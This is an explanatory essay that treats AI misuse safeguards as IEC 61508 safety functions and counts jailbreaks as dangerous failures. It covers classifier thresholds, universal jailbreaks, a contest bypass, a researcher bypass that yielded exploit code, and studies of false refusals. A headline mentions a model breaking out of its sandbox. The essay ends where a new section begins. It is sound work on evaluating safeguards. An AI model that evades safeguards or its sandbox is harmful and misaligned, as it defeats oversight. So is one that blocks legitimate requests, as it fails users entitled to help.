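# Treating AI Misuse Safeguards as Safety Functions, with Jailbreaks as Failures

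## Functional safety and AI misuse safeguards

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with protective systems, which stand by during normal operation and have to act when something goes wrong. Chemical plants and railways depend on such systems, and engineers judge them by how reliably they act when needed. An AI misuse safeguard is a technical measure to stop users from getting harmful help from an AI system, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or using a separate program to screen messages. Most users ask for nothing harmful, so these safeguards also matter mainly when someone does. Treating them as safety functions means judging them the same way, by how likely they are to fail when a harmful request arrives. A successful jailbreak then counts as a failure.

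The central reference for functional safety is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Standards for process plants, railways, cars and machinery build on it. AI developers rarely use its vocabulary. They talk about safeguards and attacker effort, meaning the time, skill and resources someone needs to get past the safeguards, so describing their work in terms of functional safety is usually an interpretation.

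### A pressure vessel and its shutdown

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a vessel that separates gas from liquid. The mixture explodes if it escapes into the air. If a valve on the outlet closes by mistake, the mixture keeps flowing in, the pressure climbs, and the vessel may eventually burst. To prevent this, engineers fit a pressure sensor, a programmable controller and a shutdown valve on the inlet. When the pressure passes a set limit, the controller closes the inlet. A mechanical relief valve, which needs no electronics, is a second line of defence.

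The vessel is the *equipment under control* (EUC). By definition, the EUC excludes the safety systems, because engineers add those only after working out how the equipment alone can harm people. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the explosive mixture under pressure. The *safe state* is the condition in which safety is achieved, here an inlet that stays shut so that nothing more feeds the pressure. The *safety function* is the action the protective system must take to reach or keep a safe state when a specified hazard arises, in this case "close the inlet on high pressure". Each time the function must act is a *demand*, and engineers say that the system "trips" when it acts.

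The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that the safety function does not act when a demand arrives. Multiplying it by the rate of demands gives the rate of accidents that get past the function. In Lundteigen's example the outlet closes wrongly once a year, and the plant owner will tolerate an overpressure accident no more than once in 1,000 years. Something has to cut the risk by a factor of 1,000. She allots a factor of 100 to the electronic shutdown and 10 to the relief valve:

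1 per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 per 1,000 years

The shutdown therefore needs a PFD of 1/100. The multiplication is valid only if the two protections fail independently, a condition that becomes a problem later.

IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), which set how dependable a safety function must be. Each level has two numerical bands. The PFD band applies to low-demand functions, which face less than one demand a year on average. The other band limits dangerous failures per hour and applies to functions that face more demands or run continuously.

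| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

According to Lundteigen and Rausand in *Concepts and Requirements*, a SIL 2 function fails less than once in 100 demands or, in high-demand mode, less than once in 100 years (they round a year up to 10,000 hours). The vessel's shutdown is borderline on both demand rate and PFD, because one demand a year is right at the edge of low demand and a PFD of exactly 1/100 is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Lundteigen uses the PFD band and picks SIL 2, the more cautious grade. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they doubt anyone can build and run a function that reliable, though railway signalling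 often relies on it.

Besides setting a numerical target, a SIL determines how much redundancy the hardware needs, which programming methods the engineers may use, and how strictly they must check their own work. These rules exist because the calculated figures mainly capture one kind of failure.

A *random hardware failure* occurs at a random time because of physical degradation, such as wear in a valve. The other kind of failure is systematic. Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, defines a *systematic failure* (2014) as one related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, process or procedures can remove. Typical cases are a programming error, a valve fitted backwards, or a gas detector with its protective cover still on. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, describe two stages. First someone makes a mistake, which may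 lie hidden for years. Then a triggering condition occurs and the function fails, and it will fail again every time the condition returns until somebody corrects the mistake. A system that looks free of such faults under one set of conditions may still have them under another.

According to a note in the 2010 edition, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones. Not everyone accepts this, and the dispute is directly relevant to jailbreaks.

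Engineers also distinguish dangerous failures from safe ones. A *dangerous failure* keeps the safety function from acting when it should. A *safe failure* makes it act when nothing is wrong, or makes that more likely. The resulting "spurious trip" reduces the plant's output without endangering anyone. The specification for a shutdown function in a process plant must still state the highest rate of spurious trips the owner will accept.

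### A hosted assistant and its safeguards

When a company runs an AI assistant on its own servers, every request passes through its machines, whether users type it into an app or send it from their own software. The company can therefore put checks around the large language model that writes the replies, as well as inside it. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can leave off the outer checks.

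The check inside the model is *refusal training*. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, until it usually declines requests of that type. This does not necessarily erase the knowledge needed to fulfill them. The same numerical parameters produce both the tendency to refuse and the ability to help.

Classifiers form the next layer. An *input classifier* is a program, often a smaller AI model, that scores a user's message for signs of misuse before the assistant answers. An *output classifier* scores the reply and can cut it off partway. Each classifier acts when a score passes a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier catches more harmful requests but also produces more *false blocks*, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard stops, such as a question from a toxicologist or a novelist.

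*Monitoring* works on a longer timescale. Automated tools, and sometimes staff, search past conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. If they find someone who keeps seeking dangerous help, the company can *ban the account*. The person may already have received some of that help, so a ban mostly prevents later requests, and only to the extent that the company can stop the person from opening a new account.

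A *jailbreak* is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks are narrow and work for one question but fail for the next. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works for a whole class of harmful requests. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker whose project may need answers to dozens of questions. With narrow jailbreaks, the attacker has to search again at each step, but a universal one can be reused and is worth sharing with others.

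### Why a helpful answer can be a failure

Lundteigen and Rausand use the definition of failure in IEC's vocabulary, under which an item fails when it loses the ability to perform a required function. Suppose someone gets past an AI assistant's safeguards and receives a correct, clearly written answer to a request for help with a weapon. If the assistant's required function is to answer questions well, it has not failed, and a muddled, useless answer would have been a worse outcome. The servers ran and the model replied accurately, so there was no malfunction.

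Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended. She argues that in system safety, the intention itself can cause harm, and the analysis has to start from what a system does to others even when it meets its specification. In her example, a self-driving car has one requirement to get into the correct lane for an approaching turn, and a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a set limit. The car could meet the first requirement while violating the second.

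The developer can do the same for the assistant by writing down a second required function alongside "answer the user's questions", which is "withhold harmful help when someone asks for it", and assigning it to the safeguards. The weapon answer is then a dangerous failure of the second function, however well the model performed the first. Khlaaf's argument is about AI systems in general. Applying it to refusals and jailbreaks is an interpretation, but one that follows the order of work in IEC 61508, where engineers first assess the equipment without safeguards and then define functions to contain its hazards.

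Khlaaf is much less hopeful about the numbers and sees two obstacles to applying the SIL method to AI. First, nobody has a good way to set the tolerable risk for a given harm, since AI failures are novel and hard to quantify. Second, the techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification, do not transfer to machine learning, where the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Her paper is from March 2023, and methods have advanced since, but both obstacles apply to misuse safeguards as much as to any other use of AI. One can accept the safety function as a way of thinking and still reject any claim that a given safeguard "meets SIL 2".

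### The mapping, and where it strains

| Concept | Pressure vessel | Hosted assistant | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment under control | The vessel | The model without its safeguards | Refusal training is part of the model |
| Hazard | Explosive mixture under pressure | Harmful help that the model could give | Harm depends on what the user does next |
| Demand | Overpressure | Harmful request | An attacker designs the request |
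| Safety function | Trip: close the inlet | Refuse or block | No gauge measures harmfulness |
| Safe state | Inlet shut | No harmful help delivered | The user can try again at once |
| Dangerous failure | Inlet stays open | Successful jailbreak | Systematic, not random |
| Safe failure | Spurious trip | False block | Little |

The first row fits poorly because engineers can separate the vessel from its shutdown system, but developers cannot separate refusal training from the model. Classifiers fit better, since a developer can remove one, test it alone and put it back. The layers may still not be independent. If a developer trains the model and the classifier on similar examples of misuse, a request unlike those examples may get past both. Lundteigen and Rausand warn of the same problem in plants, where engineers may copy a systematic fault into several channels, which then all fail together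 under the right conditions. They call this a common cause failure. When it is possible, multiplying 1/100 by 1/10 does not give the probability that both layers fail.

A bigger problem is that the demands on a misuse safeguard come from attackers, who can study it and look for a way around it, whereas a shutdown system responds to physical faults such as a stuck outlet valve. If a safeguard missed one harmful request in 100, purely at random, someone who sent 100 such requests would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even without learning anything from the refusals. A PFD that a developer measures on typical harmful requests therefore applies to typical users, and may be a very poor guide to how the safeguard performs against a determined one.

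A popular assistant will surely receive harmful requests more than once a year, so by IEC 61508's definitions its safeguard works in high-demand mode, and the relevant column of the SIL table is the one that limits dangerous failures per hour. For SIL 1, the lowest grade, the limit is roughly one failure in ten years. A company that found one new jailbreak a month would exceed it by a factor of more than 100. Perhaps failures should be counted per account or per attacker instead of across the whole service, but the standard gives no guidance on that choice. The PFD is still a useful idea for safeguards, but the bands in the table are, for now, hard to apply honestly.

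Finally, jailbreaks concern both safety and security. Khlaaf distinguishes safety work, which keeps a system from harming its surroundings, from security work, which keeps hostile surroundings from harming the system. A jailbreak involves both because an attacker manipulates the model, and the model's output then endangers other people. Khlaaf accounts for this overlap by treating a security threat as one type of hazard within a wider safety analysis.

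### The third edition of IEC 61508

In Lundteigen's reading, the 2010 edition does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions at all. She points to four properties it requires of safety software that a trained model can hardly offer: a correct specification, no built-in design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. A model's specification is only implicit in its training data, and nobody can review the model line by line as they would ordinary code.

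A third edition will loosen this. IEC circulated a draft of Part 4, which holds the definitions, for a vote on 14 February 2025. The draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for "software technology classes", IEC's term for categories of artificial intelligence. BSI, the British standards body, opened the draft scope of Part 1 for comment. Under that scope, the standard applies on its own to class I software, but applies to class II only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it applies only to the hardware that runs the software.

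The new edition had not come out by mid-November 2026. IEC registered the final text of Part 4 on 1 June 2026. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November, and IEC's project record still listed that part as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. The page's dates are not entirely reliable, since it puts the draft vote in early 2026, about a year after IEC circulated the Part 4 draft, but the forecast fits the recent votes. The companion specification may take longer, because Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains the worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

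Publication will resolve few questions about misuse safeguards. The AI provisions concern software that carries out a safety function, such as a neural network that detects a dangerous condition in a plant. A misuse classifier could arguably count as such software, but the draft scope does not mention chat assistants or refusals. The new Part 1 requires engineers to consider malicious acts during the hazard and risk analysis, and refers them to other standards for detailed security requirements. In a plant, engineers typically worry about an intruder tampering with the shutdown system, whereas with an assistant the malicious act is the demand on the safeguard.

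## Writing down what the safeguard must prevent

An event counts as a failure only if someone has already written down what should have happened instead. Engineers do this in a *safety requirements specification*, which lists what must trigger each safety function, what the function must then do, and how quickly and reliably it must do it. AI developers usually begin with a usage policy, which lists what users must not do with the model but does not specify what the safeguards should do when someone ignores the policy.

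### From a usage policy to a requirement

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, proposed a remedy in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025), which sets out five principles as successive steps. In the first, the developer states its requirements. The institute's blog post about the paper, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, gives the example of a policy that forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. The developer rewrites it as a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. If a user then carries out such an attack, the user has broken the policy and the safeguards have failed to meet the requirement. The institute also advises developers to name the threat actors they are considering and state their assumptions, since a safeguard that stops a curious teenager may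 not stop a state laboratory.

In the second step, the developer describes the safeguards it plans to use. *System safeguards*, such as refusal training and classifiers, apply to people who already have access. *Access safeguards* keep threat actors out, and *maintenance safeguards* keep the other safeguards effective over time. The plan does not cover measures against theft of the model.

Third, the developer gathers evidence, which can come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the safeguards, from tests on existing sets of requests, or from automated attacks. The AI Security Institute wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or at least to assess it. Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can invalidate results that were sound at launch. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet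 the requirements, and writes out its reasoning for others to criticize. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

### What an engineer would add

A plant engineer would recognize the first two steps in the institute's post as the start of a safety requirements specification, but would ask for more. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), which applies IEC 61508 to process plants, requires the specification to include the safe state, the assumed sources and rate of demands, the trip points, the output actions, the response time, the SIL and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips. The table compares the main items with the two steps. The pairing is an interpretation, since the post does not mention functional safety.

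| Item | Pressure vessel | Hosted assistant | In the institute's first two steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Explosive mixture under pressure | Help with a cyberattack | Yes |
| Source of demands | Outlet valve closes by mistake, once a year | Named threat actors | Yes, but without a rate |
| Trigger | Pressure above a set limit | A request for forbidden help | Only in the policy's wording |
| Action | Close the inlet | Refuse or block | Yes |
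| Response time | Before the vessel can burst | Before the user receives harmful detail | No |
| Required integrity | SIL 2 | No agreed figure | No |
| Limit on needless action | Highest spurious trip rate | Highest rate of false blocks | No |

Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a member of the IEC 61511 committee, explains response time with a reactor whose cooling pump fails. The temperature rises slowly, so minutes may pass before the sensor reads the trip temperature. The safety function can act only after that, and it must finish before the vessel ruptures. Marszal's standard limit is ten seconds: one for the sensor, one for the controller and eight for the valve, which moves slowly. He wants a separate limit for each component, because a limit for the whole chain is of little use to a valve supplier.

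An assistant has a response time too if it shows its reply word by word as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a contest in which Anthropic invited 405 people to get past the classifiers around one of its models. One entry looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the participants. The researchers attributed this to the surrounding infrastructure, not the classifier. In a plant, an engineer would count a valve that closed late as a failure of the safety function even if the sensor worked, because the function covers the whole chain.

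IEC's list also specifies which safety functions must work in each operating mode of the plant. An AI model has something similar to operating modes when a company offers it in several versions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one underlying model in June 2026 as both Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Each version needs its own specification. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration, not just once per model.

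### Why the trigger is hard to define

A gauge can show whether pressure has passed its limit, but no instrument can measure the harm in a request, because the same question about a drug overdose can come from a nurse or a poisoner. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that wherever developers draw the line for refusals, they will turn away some legitimate users and let some adversaries through. A safeguard can try to infer the context from the conversation, but an attacker can invent that context. The paper proposes checking the users themselves, for example by verifying their institution or identity.

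In biology, the work itself can look the same whether its purpose is beneficial or harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

One option is to restrict the specification to requests that are harmful whoever makes them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, while building test questions for FAR.AI, a research organization that tests the safeguards of leading models. For their more technical set, they avoided questions that were harmful only because of the stated intent. Someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot into a crowd, for instance, can simply ask how to get a gun. Two outside experts then rated each question. In chemistry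 and explosives they partly disagreed about what was harmful, perhaps because legitimate industry uses many of the same materials and procedures. If specialists cannot always agree on whether a request is harmful, a classifier trained on such judgements will have the same ambiguity.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. In an early July 2026 post, it listed what the Fable 5 classifiers should do with each.

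| Class | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses) | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Managing security patches | Allow |

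Anthropic considers prohibited actions far more useful to attackers than to defenders. For high-risk dual use, it says the difference between legitimate and harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier that has only the text cannot determine this, so the specification blocks professionals as well as criminals. In the two lower classes, Anthropic accepts some false blocks as a safety margin.

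The boundary between the two dual-use classes also changes. Finding a software vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk if they could. A competitor's new release can therefore move a request from high-risk to low-risk without any change to Fable 5. Anthropic has since changed the rule as well. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, the newer model allows vulnerability discovery in source code at all access levels. An answer that counted as a failure in July might have been acceptable in September, so a failure count is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the specification was used.

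Anthropic writes its triggers as a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to generate training examples, from which the classifier learns. This partly answers Lundteigen's objection that a trained model's specification is only implicit in its training data, since people can read and correct the rules. But the classifier may still have learned something slightly different from the rules. Their wording also matters. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to spell out benign uses and retrained the classifier, and in its tests the system diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

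### Three definitions of failure

After defining the trigger, the developer must decide which answers count as failures. The broadest definition covers any answer that breaks the policy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for an industry benchmark, in which each answer either violates the standard or does not. The paper distinguishes the hazard (the type of harm) from the attack (the method for bringing it about) and the risk (how likely and how severe the harm is). A yes-or-no verdict leaves out severity, so a mildly violating answer and a complete set of instructions each count as one failure.

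On this definition, a failure can happen without a jailbreak. The eight models in the benchmark gave violating answers to about 11 per cent of the prompts with no attack applied. That rate does not apply to harmful requests in general, because the researchers chose only prompts that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a screening round. They also left out requests for specialized advice, such as medical or legal questions, where the main rule is that the model must add a disclaimer. They reasoned that anyone who bothers to use a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

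A second definition grades each answer against what a model without safeguards would provide. Sharma and colleagues use a list of details expected in a harmful answer, and an automated grader awards points for those it finds. An answer with 6 points out of 12 would score 0.5. The comparison helps separate the safeguard's effect from the model's limits, because an answer can also be vague when the model lacks information about the subject.

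The result of grading depends on where the cut-off is set. Participants in Anthropic's contest tried to get answers to ten harmful questions. Nobody got all ten when answers needed half the detail of an unrestricted model's, and nobody got more than six when they needed a similar level of detail. Timm and colleagues use three scores instead of one. An answer must reach 0.75 for compliance with the request, 0.75 for relevance, and 0.5 for the share of listed harmful content it contains.

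The third definition counts techniques instead of answers, and treats only a universal jailbreak as a failure. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert gets significant help only if the answers are reliably accurate, cover the vast majority of the questions that come up, and are specific enough to follow. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75 per cent of test requests in at least one of five domains, such as biology or cybersecurity. In July 2026, they tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each model and found 63 universal ones for Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, and none for Claude Fable 5. A model with a count of zero may still have answered many of the requests, since a technique that worked on 70 per cent of them in each domain would not count.

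### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by harm and breadth. A *minor* jailbreak gets past the classifiers, but only for requests they block as a precaution or sometimes for ambiguous ones. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. The most serious type is the *universal* jailbreak.

This distinction was central to a dispute in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same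 demonstration.

The safeguard failed if judged by what the classifiers were supposed to block, but it held if judged by whether it kept Fable 5's distinctive abilities out of reach. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the second reading, but it named the weaker models it used for comparison, so others can check the claim.

### Ten results and three failure counts

Suppose a tester tries one jailbreak on ten harmful questions from a single domain and scores each answer by how much of the detail in an unprotected model's answer it contains. The scores here are invented.

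| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are seven failures if any harmful detail breaks the policy, and four if an answer must contain at least half the detail. If the failure has to be a universal jailbreak, meaning at least half the detail on more than 75 per cent of the questions, there are none, because the technique produces that much detail on only 40 per cent. It would still fall below the threshold if any harmful detail were enough, since seven out of ten is 70 per cent.

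The developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 70 per cent, a failure rate of 40 per cent, or no universal jailbreak. Only the two failure rates resemble a probability of failure on demand (PFD), and they apply only to the questions the tester chose.

The right definition depends on the threat actor in the requirement. For a novice with a long project, the universal definition seems to fit, but it misses combinations of jailbreaks. Suppose a second jailbreak gets detailed answers to questions 5 to 10, only 60 per cent of the set. It is not universal either, but the two together answer all ten questions. A skilled criminal may need just one working exploit, which favours grading each answer. Maple and colleagues say child sexual exploitation is the only category in their benchmark whose content has no lawful purpose, so it makes sense to count every violating answer in that category.

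For the novice, a developer might write this requirement: "A person without specialist training, using an ordinary account and a stated amount of effort, must not be able to get detailed answers to more than a stated share of a fixed set of questions, whatever combination of techniques they use. An answer counts as detailed if it has at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer." This is clumsier than "users must not build weapons", but a tester could show that a safeguard fails it.

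## Choosing what happens when misuse is detected

Once a developer has defined harmful help, it still has to choose what the user gets instead. Plant engineers start from the safe state. Lundteigen writes that protective systems intervene to "restore the safe state", which presumes that one exists. For a stamping press, the obvious safe state is off, because a press without power cannot crush anyone's hand. An aircraft in flight has no safe "off" state. Stopping its engines increases the danger, so designers have to keep the essential functions working until the crew can land.

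A refusal is like the stopped press in that it keeps the model from giving harmful help. It may not keep the people involved safe, because that depends on what was going on when the user asked.

### Four refusals

Suppose a biologist asks for help modifying a virus and the assistant refuses. Nothing in the laboratory changes, and the main drawback is delay. Helping, however, could cause very great harm. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that models of this class could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models could. The virus in the test is used to deliver gene therapies, but Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous one. Refusing in this case is much like stopping the press, unless the biologist is working on a vaccine during an epidemic.

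A hospital's network administrator might ask the assistant, during a ransomware attack, to find the vulnerability the intruders used. The attack continues whether or not the assistant replies, and refusing only takes away one of the administrator's tools. Refusal is therefore not a safe default in this case, just as shutting down the engines is not safe for an aircraft in flight.

Medical questions fall in between. Someone who wants a blood test explained can usually wait for a doctor, but a parent whose child has just swallowed some pills needs help immediately. For that parent, a reply that says only "I can't help with that" is worse than one that withholds the toxic dose but tells them to call emergency services at once.

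The fourth case is an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. If a safeguard stops it after it has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, the records are split between two systems, which may be worse than moving all of them or none. Such stops can be hard to foresee. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Opus 5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the agent opens during a task can trigger them. A plant engineer would specify a shutdown sequence because the order in which valves close matters. A developer could similarly require the agent to finish or undo its current step before it stops, and to record what it has done.

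### Most blocks hit legitimate users

The choice of response matters more because safeguards also block people who have no bad intentions. These false blocks are the counterpart of spurious trips. Even in a plant, a spurious trip can carry some danger, because shutting down and restarting are among the plant's riskiest operations.

For an AI assistant, the share of blocks that are false depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest.

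| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

99 of roughly 5,100 blocks are correct, or about 2 per cent. The classifier makes few mistakes per request, but legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. For half the blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only one legitimate request in 10,000.

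A second check reduces false blocks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a design in which a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model reviews only the requests the probe flags. If a second stage in the invented service cleared 90 per cent of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, 500 false blocks would remain, and about 17 per cent of blocks would be correct.

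Measured rates of false refusal depend on the test prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on several collections of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. Refusal rates were between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent on older collections, but between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent on a newer one. Neither range describes ordinary traffic, because people wrote or selected these prompts to look unsafe. The gap suggests that a low refusal rate on an older collection is weak evidence that a model rarely refuses harmless requests. On one hard collection, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2 per cent of the prompts and its classifier blocked another 17.4 per cent, so a test of the model alone would have missed most of the false blocks.

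Some false blocks affect people who are trying to reduce harm. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that refuse to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language, a task that requires showing them the hateful text. Neither the length of the text nor the complexity of its sentences explained the refusals. False blocks can also hinder safety research. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or a weaker model answered them. These studies mostly count refusals, which is much easier than finding out how a refusal harmed the person who received it.

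### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls the extra band of blocked requests a *safety margin*. Similarly, an engineer sets the trip pressure well below the pressure that would burst the vessel, so that the inlet still closes in time if the sensor reads slightly low.

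The margin has a second use in a safeguard, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests inside it. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. After a bypass contributed to the model's suspension in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The comparison with pressure has a limit. Pressure has to pass the trip point before it reaches the bursting point, so a margin always gives some warning, but a jailbreak can make a very harmful request look clearly benign, so that it never enters the margin. The margin therefore helps against small errors of judgement but much less against a complete misreading.

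A wide margin blocks legitimate use, as it did when Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic defended the early release by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On 7 August 2026 it narrowed the block. It rewrote the rules with comments from experts inside and outside the company, rather than simply raising the classifier's threshold, and checked that the retrained version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. Fable 5 could then answer questions about symptoms and laboratory results itself. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

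Anthropic has described the resulting 85 per cent reduction in two ways. In August, it described a cut in biology-related fallbacks (cases where a weaker model answers instead) across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as a cut in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second claim is narrower, and could be true even if nothing had improved for a working virologist.

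Anthropic then cut interventions further. According to the September announcement, cybersecurity interventions fell by around 60 per cent per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that fall came from the new rule on vulnerability discovery, not from a more accurate classifier. In November, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with its predecessor, with falls of 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

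A percentage cut in false blocks does not show what share of the remaining blocks are wrong. If the invented service cut its false blocks by 85 per cent and still caught 99 harmful requests a day, it would wrongly block 750 requests a day, and only about 12 per cent of its blocks would be correct.

### Refusing outright or answering in part

If most blocked users have done nothing wrong, the response they get matters a good deal. A full refusal helps an attacker least and is the easiest response to specify and test. But it also gives legitimate users nothing, and training a model to refuse can make it rely too much on how a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows this with o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. When asked for the same pyrotechnic details in two wordings, o3 refused the one that sounded more malicious and fully answered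 the other.

The researchers, who work at OpenAI, proposed *safe completions* instead. The model learns to choose among three responses. It answers harmless questions in full, gives general, non-operational guidance where the subject is restricted but not forbidden, and otherwise declines with a short reason and some alternatives. During training, an automated grader gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

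*r* = *h* × *s*

In an example with invented scores, a complete set of dangerous instructions has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, while a general answer that points to a legitimate alternative, with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, gets 0.6. This encourages the model to be useful in some other way when it cannot safely do what the user asked. The safety score is based on a policy whose test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A user who says they want to hurt someone still gets a refusal, even to a general question.

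Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In a controlled pair of models that differed only in their safety training, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety on malicious prompts stayed about the same overall but fell slightly on those about illicit activity. On a separate sample of 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by a wider margin, but those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method.

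The failures also became less severe. Among the unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. A yes-or-no count of policy violations would not show this improvement.

Whether a partial answer counts as a false block depends on the definition. The rating guide in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information. Yuan and colleagues would score a safe answer that partly addresses the request 3 out of 4 for helpfulness. A toxicologist who asks for a specific mechanism and gets an overview might well agree with the stricter guide. A developer could therefore appear to reduce false blocks by replacing refusals with vague answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, in which the model still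 refuses the same requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

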